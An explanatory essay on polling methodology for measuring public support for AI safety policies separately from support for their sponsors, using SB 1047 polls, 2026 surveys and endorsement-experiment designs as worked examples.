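# Measuring public support for AI safety policy separately from support for its sponsors

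## What has to be separated, and which evidence can do it

At its simplest, public support for an AI safety policy is the share of people who favor a rule on artificial intelligence, such as requiring companies to test their most capable systems before releasing them. Polls and votes rarely measure that share alone, because most rules are already backed by a politician, party, company or campaign group by the time the public hears of them. Respondents and voters may be reacting to the rule, to its backers, or to both.

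A survey of 1,007 likely American voters on September 15 and 16, 2026 measured both reactions. About three quarters put safety ahead of innovation in AI, while 19% approved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI policy. The results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), does not name the pollster. Its method note closely matches the one in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), so the survey is very probably the work of that think tank. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes the institute as favoring a cautious approach to deploying AI.

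| Share of likely voters (%) | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety first in AI | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| Put innovation first in AI | 12 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove of it | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure about it | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |

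The gap between Democrats and Republicans widens as questions focus more directly on Trump, from 7 points on safety to 36 points on his handling of AI and 73 points on him as president.

The table doesn't quite support the conclusion that voters want AI safety rules and reject Trump's. "Safety first" is a priority rather than a rule, and somebody can hold it while disliking every safety bill in Congress. "Handling of AI policy" may have made respondents think of data centers, jobs, China or simply Trump. The 29% who were unsure have not rejected anything. If respondents answered the questions in the order of the sheet, they had rated Trump twice before they were asked about their own priorities.

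Other pollsters found a similar pattern. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that included both kinds of question. In that survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points, while 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points.

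### Three quantities and the people behind them

Measuring support for a policy separately from support for its sponsors requires distinguishing three quantities. A sponsor is any political party, politician, company, AI lab or campaign group that publicly promotes a policy. *Policy support* is the share of people who favor a stated rule when nothing indicates who sponsors it. *Sponsor approval* is the share who view the sponsor favorably, whatever they think of the policy. The *sponsor effect* is the change in support for the same policy when a sponsor's name appears beside it.

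Researchers cannot infer how much a sponsor changes support for a policy from how popular the sponsor is. A popular politician may add nothing to support for a rule that people already like, and an unpopular company may not reduce support for a rule if few people recognize the company's name. In a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 26% of respondents viewed OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman favorably and 30% unfavorably, but 44% had no opinion.

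Approval also depends heavily on which sponsor the pollster asks about. In the same week that Trump's own ratings on AI looked so poor, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives a clearer example from the Pew Research Center. Equal shares of the two parties were more concerned than excited about AI, but 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it well. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

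The American sponsors that matter most from 2024 to 2026 are these:

- The Trump administration has fought state AI laws, and in December 2025, as Reyner (2025), in *Fabrizio Poll*, reported, Trump said he would withhold broadband money from states whose laws it judged a hindrance.
- The Republican Party is Trump's party, though its voters are much less sure of him on AI than on anything in general.
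- The Democratic Party is in opposition in Washington, and its voters lean somewhat more toward regulation.
- OpenAI is the company that makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic is the company that makes the chatbot Claude.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that promotes what it calls a positive agenda for AI innovation, with money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among others, according to Scripps News.
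- Public First, which operates as Public First Action, backs candidates who want more government oversight of AI, and half of its donations have come from Anthropic.

### Writing the problem down

Let Y(policy, sponsor) equal 1 if a person favors a particular policy when it is presented with a particular sponsor, and 0 if not. Policy support is the average of Y(policy, no name) over many people, which is the percentage who favor the policy when no sponsor is named.

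To isolate the policy, change the rule and keep the sponsor as it was:

Y(rule A, same sponsor) − Y(rule B, same sponsor)

To isolate the sponsor, keep the rule word for word and change only the name:

Y(rule A, sponsor X) − Y(rule A, no name)

Suppose, with invented figures, that compulsory safety audits draw 70% support with no sponsor named and 60% as Trump's proposal, while a voluntary pledge draws 50% and 48%. With no sponsor named, audits beat the pledge by 20 points. Trump's name lowers support for the audits by 10 points and for the pledge by 2, so its effect depends on the policy. Comparing audits with no sponsor named to Trump's pledge gives a 22-point gap, which mixes the difference between the policies with the effect of his name. Averages can also hide differences between parties. If the sample were half Democrats and half Republicans, a 10-point drop overall could combine a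 10-point gain among Republicans with a 30-point drop among Democrats.

"Policy" in this notation has to include the alternative offered to the respondent. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of likely voters backed banning a local data center when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% backed the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. Changing the alternative lowered support by 19 points without any change of sponsor.

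The question "Do you support X's plan?" measures only the average of Y(plan, X), so it can't separate support for the plan from the effect of X's name. If 60% agree, the plan might have 75% support on its merits and lose 15 points because of X's name, or have 45% and gain 15.

A May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters shows how easily a mixture of support for a policy and support for its sponsor can be mistaken for support for the policy alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, described an AI agreement with China that would keep AI away from terrorists and nuclear weapons and let America set the global standard. The pollsters then asked whether respondents would support "President Trump negotiating this kind of agreement," and 77% said they would. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* also reported that 89% agreed with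 Trump's recent statements that advanced AI needs some safeguards. Republicans may well want both the agreement and the safeguards, but they may also be agreeing with their president, and neither percentage can distinguish the two.

On a question in the same poll that didn't mention Trump, 81% would let the federal government delay the release of an AI system that national security experts judged a serious threat. The difference between this and the 77% on the question that mentioned him doesn't measure Trump's effect, because the two questions describe different rules and the second also carries the authority of national security experts.

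### "No sponsor" is also a choice

Leaving the sponsor's name out of a survey question is the right approach for many purposes, because it gives every rule the same starting point. But this only measures what people think of a rule when the pollster doesn't tell them whose it is, and legislators, campaigners and voters rarely encounter a rule without a sponsor's name attached.

Leaving a backer's name out of a question also doesn't stop people from thinking of one. Information about who backs or opposes a policy is a *cue*, something people use to decide what to think of it, and they can get cues from the news. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 Trump wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". The September survey in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center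 Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Anyone who had followed the news knew Trump's position, so the result is some evidence that his endorsement had not won over his voters. It doesn't show what those voters would have thought if he had said nothing.

Respondents' guesses about who is behind a rule can also change while the question stays the same. Rocco noted that in May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order for stronger oversight of AI models. By mid-September Trump was calling the AI companies' warnings a "HOAX". A Republican who read an unsigned oversight rule might have assumed in May that it was the president's and in September that he opposed it. If support fell between those months, a pollster could mistake a new guess for a new opinion of the rule. Company names may also work as party labels. John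 Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right" in its data.

Someone deciding whether a rule suits the public has good reason to measure Y(policy, no name). Y(policy, likely sponsor) is better for predicting how the rule would fare in a campaign, and naming the opponents as well is better still. It is a mistake to measure one version and report the result as if it were the other.

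### Chance, samples and margins of error

Researchers cannot observe the same person judging a rule with and without a named sponsor at the same moment. Someone who has just judged the rule without a sponsor no longer comes fresh to the version with one. Researchers therefore compare groups, and need a way to make the groups alike.

*Random assignment* can separate support for a rule from support for its sponsor. A computer randomly decides whether each respondent sees the rule with a sponsor's name or the same rule without it. With enough respondents, both groups will contain about the same mix of parties, ages and temperaments, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If support then differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the sponsor's name caused the difference.

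*Random sampling* uses chance differently, to choose who enters the survey. This lets a researcher generalize from a thousand people to a country. Pew, for example, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. A survey can have either kind of randomness without the other.

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true share by a little, and a second sample would miss it by a different amount. The *margin of error* describes the usual size of that miss. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of n people it is, at the customary 95% level,

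1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

or about 3.1 points for 1,007 people. The September sheet gives 4.0. Weighting probably accounts for the difference: pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the electorate, and this costs precision. A margin of 4.0 is what about 600 unweighted interviews would give.

Adding and subtracting the margin gives a *confidence interval*. For the 76% who put safety first, it runs from 72% to 80%. The "95%" means that if pollsters repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true share. The margin covers only chance variation in who gets sampled. The September respondents came from web panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and the margin doesn't account for how they differ from everyone else. It doesn't cover bad questions either. Fox News (2026) warned in the notes to its own AI poll that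 wording and order can influence results.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In AP-NORC's *May 2026 Topline* (2026), the margin was 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults, but 5.9 for the 412 Republicans and 5.8 for the 486 Democrats. The margin for the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is about 8 points. If the party groups in the September poll were of similar size, its 7-point gap on safety could be due to chance, but its 36-point gap on Trump's handling of AI could not. Experiments have the same problem because they also split the sample. With 1,000 people in two groups of 500, the margin on the sponsor effect is about 6 points even before weighting, so a real effect of 4 points could easily go undetected.

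### Four kinds of evidence

An ordinary *survey item* gives everyone the same wording. If the item is masked, meaning it describes a policy without naming its source, no visible sponsor affects the answers. They can still depend on the wording, the alternatives and respondents' private guesses about the sponsor. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll illustrates the strength and the weakness of this method. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, a gap of only five points. But support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it, so wording alone can matter as much as naming many sponsors would.

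In a *survey experiment*, researchers show everyone the same policy text and randomly assign which sponsor's name each respondent sees. This is the only one of the four that isolates the sponsor effect by design. It does not separate what respondents may infer from a name like "Trump" about party, motive or what the rule would actually do. It also measures a reaction to a few words on a screen, whereas a campaign repeats the name for months while opponents respond.

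A *ballot measure* is a proposal that voters accept or reject directly. All voters in the jurisdiction decide on the same legal text, the result has consequences, and the vote is on the rule itself rather than on a candidate. However, voters have usually heard who supports and opposes the measure, and only those who turn out are counted. Some also vote no out of attachment to existing arrangements, which is one reason ballot results differ from polls. Because the same text isn't put to a second vote with different backers, the result alone can't separate support for the policy from support for its sponsors.

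Of these kinds of evidence, the *candidate vote* controls for the fewest other factors. It may also reflect the candidate's party, record, personality, opponents and other positions. Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a New York state lawmaker, lost his 2026 race for Congress after a group financed mostly by Leading the Future spent heavily against him. His defeat could mean that voters disliked AI regulation, that they liked it but preferred another candidate for other reasons, or that they never learned his position.

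## Writing a survey question that measures the policy

Leaving the sponsor out of a question removes one influence on the answers, but the rest of the wording can still change them a lot. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is a useful example because several groups polled on it within three months. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and follow a written safety plan. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model caused or threatened serious harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Support in polls published by then ranged from 28% to 78%.

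The AI Policy Institute polled Californians on the bill three times that summer. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the wording and results for July, when 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In early August 65% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, and late in the month The American Prospect reported a third survey with 70% in support. (The early August release also contains a 70%, but that is the share who agreed most with the supporters' arguments.)

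The 6-point rise in measured support from July to early August probably doesn't reflect a real increase. The two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Opposition also rose, by 5 points, as the share who were unsure fell by about half. Among people who took a side, support dropped from 75% to 72%. The 11-point rise from July to late August is harder to attribute to chance, but lawmakers had amended the bill in the meantime.

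The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicized a survey with a very different result. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), 28% of likely voters supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

Critics had also objected to the institute's questions, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it in that September poll.

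### Three descriptions of one bill

| | Institute, July | Opponents, August | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the bill | Companies must "conduct safety tests"; liability for catastrophic harm | A new state agency; fines | "safety protocols", audits, a state board, civil suits by the attorney general |
| Argues for it | Models could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons | Nothing | Models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
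| Argues against it | "fear mongering", "red tape", companies leaving the state | "burdensome regulations", lost investment and jobs | "centralization of power within the AI industry", harm to open-source AI |
| Inaccurate or overstated | "companies that develop advanced AI" is too broad | "small startup companies", "orders from state bureaucrats" | A board to "regulate these AI models" |
| For / against (%) | 59 / 20 | 28 / 46 | 62 / 25 |

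The opponents' question had the worst factual errors. Respondents read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, but the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, as The American Prospect pointed out. The Chamber replied that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties, but those penalties did not apply to small startups. The question's reference to a "new California state regulatory agency" had slightly more basis, since the July version of the bill included a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance.

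The opponents' question never mentions safety tests or catastrophic harm. This omission matters even more, because respondents judged an AI safety bill without learning that it was about safety.

The institute's July question presented both sides, but it made the opponents' case poorly. It had opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", which attacks supporters' motives, and a respondent could reject that accusation while sharing the worry about small developers that followed it. The question also left out the Frontier Model Division, which was narrowly the least popular of the eight provisions the survey later tested individually.

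Ball's involvement shows in the joint wording. The opponents' argument about open-source AI is one the bill's critics actually made, and it comes before the supporters' argument. The question still isn't perfectly neutral. It includes the bill's official title, which favors supporters because it begins "Safe and Secure Innovation", a goal few people oppose. It also overstates the board's role, which favors opponents. By September the bill placed the board inside an existing agency and focused it on writing auditing standards, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

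The joint poll came within three points of the July poll, so the institute's wording probably did not create the majority. The opponents' poll is the outlier, at 34 points below the joint poll, and sampling error accounts for only about 5 of those points. Nobody assigned the wordings at random, so different samples or a month of news may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the question surely explains most of it.

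None of the three questions names a politician or a party, but Democrats run California, so a Republican might well infer from "Lawmakers in Sacramento" or "state bureaucrats" that Democrats are behind the policy. The July poll's phrase, "Some policy makers", is a weaker cue.

### Content, cost and arguments

A good question begins with what the rule requires, who must comply and what happens if they don't. Otherwise, respondents guess the missing details and the pollster adds up opinions about different rules. In the July poll, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, but only 53% supported creating the new division. A pollster can therefore raise or lower measured support for the whole bill by choosing which parts to mention.

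Pollsters often leave out what a rule would cost, and people readily support a benefit that seems to be free. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested how cost affects support in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013). They showed people in four countries pairs of possible climate agreements and randomly varied the features of each, including the monthly cost to a household. Support fell as the cost rose. None of the three SB 1047 questions included an estimate of what the bill might cost an ordinary Californian, so the answers can't show how much people would pay for the bill.

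Arguments are riskier than descriptions in a survey question, because a one-sided argument changes the opinion that the pollster wants to measure. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) ran an experiment on how 2,142 Americans responded to positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive account lowered support for regulating AI. Opponents of SB 1047 also used one-sided arguments in their poll, promising jobs and investment before the question and, in the question itself, warning about losing them.

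Giving each side one argument doesn't solve the problem if one of the arguments is weak. A better method, from the joint poll, is to have a real opponent write the opposing case. A pollster can also leave out the arguments and describe the rule plainly, which is probably the best way to start if the rule is little known. The answers then show what people think of the rule itself, and a separate question can introduce the arguments afterward.

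Pollsters also need to distinguish support for a bill from agreement with its supporters. In the joint poll, 62% of respondents supported SB 1047, but only 54% of the same respondents agreed more with its proponents after considering further arguments. That share dropped to 48% when the question listed prominent people and organizations in each camp. The arguments also changed in that question, so the drop can't be attributed to the names alone. Isolating their effect would require randomly assigning which respondents see them.

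### How people may answer

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads them, which inflates support in an agree-disagree question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions.

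The highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll came from agree-disagree questions. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements on keeping AI under control, while support for oversight in questions with other formats never went above 78%. The statements covered different ideas, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a comparison of the 86% for an off switch with the 59% for national-security testing should account for format, because the first question's wording invited agreement, while the second asked people whether they supported or opposed the policy.

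Offering a choice between two policies avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the rejected option, as it did with the data center ban. In the same poll, mandatory standards beat "no regulation" by 78% to 8%, but government-led standards beat company-led ones by only 62% to 24%. Few opponents of AI rules argue for no regulation, so the second comparison better reflects the current debate. The alternative should be one that serious opponents propose. If it is to leave the law unchanged, status quo bias may also affect the answer.

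Respondents also need a way to say they have no opinion. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and colleagues asked Americans about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

A national poll on SB 1047 shows how omitting a "not sure" option can affect results. YouGov conducted it for Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill. In the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. The next question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign" and 20% "reject". Opposition rose by 8 points and support by only 2. Supporting a bill isn't quite the same as wanting it signed, but the simplest explanation is that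 most of the undecided chose "reject" when they had to choose. The group's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with the 80%.

In the institute's July poll, respondents were much more sure about a bill's aims than about how their representatives should vote on it. When the question changed from whether they supported the legislation to how their representatives should vote, the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%, and the share in favor fell from 59% to 47%.

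One argument against offering "don't know" is that it lets people avoid thinking. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and colleagues compared questions with and without the option in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), and concluded that offering it may not improve the data and may hide some real opinions. A reasonable compromise is to offer the option, then ask the undecided which way they lean, and report both figures. "Neutral", the middle answer in the opponents' poll, is not a substitute for "don't know" because it groups people who see merit on both sides with people who have no opinion.

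### Question order and strength of feeling

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley described the classic test in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950). In 1948, 37% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the country when interviewers asked that question first. The figure was 73% when interviewers had just asked whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union. People found it awkward to refuse Communist reporters a right they had just claimed for American ones.

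Rosenblatt's survey put a sales pitch for the AI industry immediately before the question on SB 1047. Respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had around 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so the jobs figure is hard to take seriously. Respondents then rated how important it was for the state to lead in AI, and 80% said very or somewhat important. Only then did they see the question on the bill, which included a warning that it might drive companies away.

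Pollsters should ask about a policy before showing respondents any persuasive messages or asking about the politicians involved. If a survey covers several policies, shuffling their order for each respondent prevents any policy from always following the same one.

Measuring how much people care also helps avoid mistaking a mild preference for a demand. Three in five Californians supported SB 1047 in July 2024, but 47% said their representative's support for it wouldn't affect their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative, and 16% said less likely. These figures probably exaggerate the bill's effect on votes, since people who already intend to vote for an incumbent can answer "more likely" even if the bill doesn't change their vote.

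Graded answers help a little. In a YouGov survey of 1,099 adult citizens (2026), 75% wanted more regulation of AI, with 48% wanting much more and 27% somewhat more. But choosing "strongly" or "much more" also requires no trade-off, and people do it often. David Quarfoot, Douglas von Kohorn and colleagues tested an alternative in *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017). They randomly gave some respondents ordinary rating scales and others a fixed budget to spread over several issues, with each additional vote on the same issue using up more of the budget than the last. Answers clustered at the extremes on the ordinary scales and were more moderate under the budget, where expressing strong feeling on one issue left less for the others. AI pollsters could adapt this method to make respondents weigh AI safety against health care or prices.

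### Briefing people before asking them

All of these techniques question respondents without informing them first, and most people have given little thought to the details of AI law. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does inform them first. It surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025, and published the full questionnaire in its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

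In the survey reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents began with a short account of what AI programs do, including expected benefits such as new drugs and known problems such as biased decisions. They then read a proposal that AI programs pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. Next they rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, presented alternately. Finally they read the proposal again, scored its acceptability from 0 to 10, and said whether they favored it. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. Respondents then considered other proposals, some with fewer arguments and some with none.

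| Share in favor (%) | All, 2025 | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | All, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before using them for important decisions | 79 | 84 | 81 | 63 | 81 |
| Audit such programs already in use | 78 | 82 | 78 | 65 | 77 |
| Disclose training information to the government on request | 74 | 77 | 76 | 61 | 72 |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) | 80 | 83 | 81 | 65 | 83 |
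| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertising | 80 | 83 | 78 | 75 | 84 |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74 | 75 | 77 | 63 | 81 |

The questions name no legislator. Notes to the questionnaire compare the testing and audit proposals to a bill by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Republicans favored both proposals at least as much as Democrats did. A masked question is meant to measure support for a policy separately from support for its sponsor, but these results don't show how many of those Republicans would still have favored the proposals with Wyden's name attached.

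A poll that asks only whether an argument is convincing can misrepresent support for the policy. Majorities found all ten arguments convincing, with between 77% and 84% finding each argument for testing convincing and between 59% and 69% finding each argument against it convincing. The proposal would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI programs, according to one opposing argument that 69% found convincing. A pollster who asked only about that argument could have reported that Americans reject government testing of AI, even though 79% of respondents favored it.

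The method has weak points. The argument in favor always came first. The description of the proposal compared testing AI to testing new drugs, which is itself an argument for it. The final question had no visible "don't know" option, so it pushed everyone to one side or the other. On the scale from 0 to 10, 70% put the testing proposal above the midpoint, which may be a better estimate of how many people actively liked it.

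A more basic objection is that briefed respondents no longer resemble the public. After twenty minutes of reading about AI regulation, they know more about it than their neighbors, and no legislator will face an electorate that has done the same. The objection is right if the aim is to forecast a vote or describe current opinion. Defenders of the method reply that they are measuring what people would think after hearing both sides, and that this is a better guide to what the public wants than a reaction to a bill people first heard of a few seconds earlier. That answer is fair as long as nobody reports the result as current opinion.

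To measure how much the briefing changes people's minds, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions without being briefed. The published Maryland survey doesn't include one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the lab brought together 202 people from across the country in October 2025 to discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law, and compared their views with those of 273 people who had not taken part.

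The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll offers a rough check on the Maryland result. Without a briefing, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. Support was 85% among those who took a side, compared with 80% in Maryland. The tests, dates and samples differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the briefing, but it gives no reason to think the briefing created the majority.

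### When the word for the technology has a sponsor

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that some technology executives adopted the term and companies planned to use it with the government. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reported that Trump later posted that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". A survey question about regulating "SI" can now bring Trump to mind without naming him, and using "AI" may come to look like opposing him.

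For now, "AI" is the much safer choice. Lawler cites a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53% thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Even Republican politicians used the new term in only about one in twelve of their online posts about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. NDTV Profit's *'Very Ineloquent’: Trump Calls For Public Vote To Rename Artificial Intelligence* reported that Trump's own online vote on a new name offered three options but not the existing name, so it can show which replacement is most popular but not whether anyone wants one.

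The new term, "superintelligence," also has an older meaning among researchers, who use it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. In an earlier YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, 63% wanted regulation to prevent such systems from existing, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. If a pollster repeated that question today, some respondents would think of a future machine and others of the chatbot on their phone, so support could fall simply because the word's meaning had changed.

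No pollster seems to have published a randomized test of "AI" against "SI" on a policy question. The nearest evidence comes from a Census Bureau business survey that changed its wording to "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the old name. IBTimes UK reported that the share of firms that didn't know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9% between two rounds. The timing suggests confusion over the term, but something else could explain the rise, because everyone in the later round may have seen the same wording and the exact date of the change isn't in the source files.

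Climate polling shows that changing a term can affect one party's answers and not the other's. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz randomly varied a single phrase in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011). Among Republicans, 44% believed that "global warming" was happening and 60% believed that "climate change" was. Among Democrats, about 87% believed it with either term.

A similar test for AI could use one rule, such as compulsory safety testing before release, and randomly assign each respondent one of four terms for what companies must test:

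- "artificial intelligence (AI)"
- "super intelligence (SI)"
- "super intelligence (SI), formerly referred to as AI"
- a plain description with no label, like the one Quinnipiac University (2026) uses, of technology that lets computers do tasks "that humans typically do"

If "SI" works as a cue from Trump, it should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. If people take it to mean a more powerful technology, support for testing should rise in both parties, and the note about the old name should remove most of the increase. If it works as the advertising its backers want, support for testing should fall in both. The last two effects could cancel out, so the pollster should also ask respondents what they pictured. That would be worth asking even without the new name, because *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a small study of 500 American adults, found that people asked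 about "AI" were not all judging the same thing.

The test would need more than 6,000 Democrats and Republicans in all, because a margin of error of 5 points on the difference between two terms within one party requires about 770 people from that party for each term. Even then, the margin on the difference between the parties' reactions would be about 7 points.

### Polls that interested groups pay for

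Much of the polling on AI policy comes from organizations that want a particular result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the more active, released a Morning Consult survey in March 2026 in which 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The release, *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who also co-founded the campaign organization Public First. The release describes the group as a policy advocacy nonprofit but doesn't mention Public First, so a reader could easily mistake the poll and the campaign for independent signs of public demand.

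A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has a stake in the result. Morning Consult is an established pollster, and the AI Policy Institute's SB 1047 figures held up when a critic helped write the questions. But the sponsor chooses what to ask and what to publish, so readers should start with the full wording of the questions rather than the headline. For example, according to Rosenblatt's summary, voters "express great concern" about laws like SB 1047, but none of the questions printed below it is about concern. They present the worry about jobs to respondents and then record how many opposed the bill.

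The order of the questions is the next thing to check, and a complete questionnaire shows it but a press release seldom does. The sample matters too. The 80% support for signing SB 1047 came from registered voters across the United States, most of whom live outside California and would never vote for its governor, although the question gave them a reason to care by saying that the bill "could have national impacts".

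Unreleased questions are the hardest problem, because a group that asks twenty questions and publishes the five most favorable can mislead people even if the wording is unbiased. The Chamber of Commerce got its SB 1047 result into a Politico newsletter before it published the full results, and The American Prospect had to obtain the wording itself. The document that eventually appeared presents its five questions as "key highlights", so there may have been others. Gaps in the numbering or jumps between subjects can reveal missing questions. If neither settles it, the reader can ask the pollster for the whole questionnaire and give the result less weight if the pollster refuses.

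## Testing what a sponsor's name adds or subtracts

An *endorsement experiment* measures the sponsor effect directly by showing survey respondents the same policy and randomly varying whether a sponsor is named and who it is. In experiments on welfare, immigration, trade and taxes, the effects range from undetectable to large enough to outweigh the policy's content. Nobody seems to have published one that randomly varies party names on an AI policy, so the evidence for AI has to come from other policy areas and from surveys that didn't name sponsors.

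### One text, several names

An endorsement experiment on compulsory safety testing of AI models could run like this:

1. The researcher writes one description of the rule.
2. Respondents state their party before they see any sponsor, so that the sponsor's name can't change the answer.
3. A computer randomly places each respondent in one of several groups, called *arms*. People in the masked arm read the rule with no name. People in each of the other arms read the same rule plus one sentence, such as "President Trump supports this proposal."
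4. Everyone answers the same question about whether they support the rule.
5. The researcher subtracts support in the masked arm from support in each named arm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each arm has 500 people, and that 70% support the rule without a name and 58% with one. The sponsor effect is 58 − 70, or −12 points. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500)

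which comes to about 6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −18 to −6. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the drop, but the experiment leaves a lot of doubt about its size.

The meaning of the −12 depends on the sentence the researcher added. "Trump supports this proposal and Democrats in Congress oppose it" contains two cues, so the researcher can't tell which one changed people's answers. Even when the sentence names only one supporter, respondents learn both that someone prominent backs the rule and who that person is. Adding an arm that reads "some members of Congress support this proposal" helps separate the two effects. The endorsement should also be real, because researchers who make one up have to tell respondents so afterward, and people who follow the news may not believe it.

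Testing more names also costs more, because each needs its own 500 people, and it makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who tests four sponsors and reports the results separately for two parties makes eight comparisons. Even if none of the names had any effect, at least one comparison would appear "significant" by chance about a third of the time. Researchers usually guard against this by announcing beforehand which comparisons matter.

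### Opposite reactions inside one average

Now suppose that the sample is half Republican and half Democratic, and that the parties react in opposite directions:

| Support for the rule (%) | No name | With the name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Democrats | 80 | 55 | −25 |
| Everyone | 70 | 65 | −5 |

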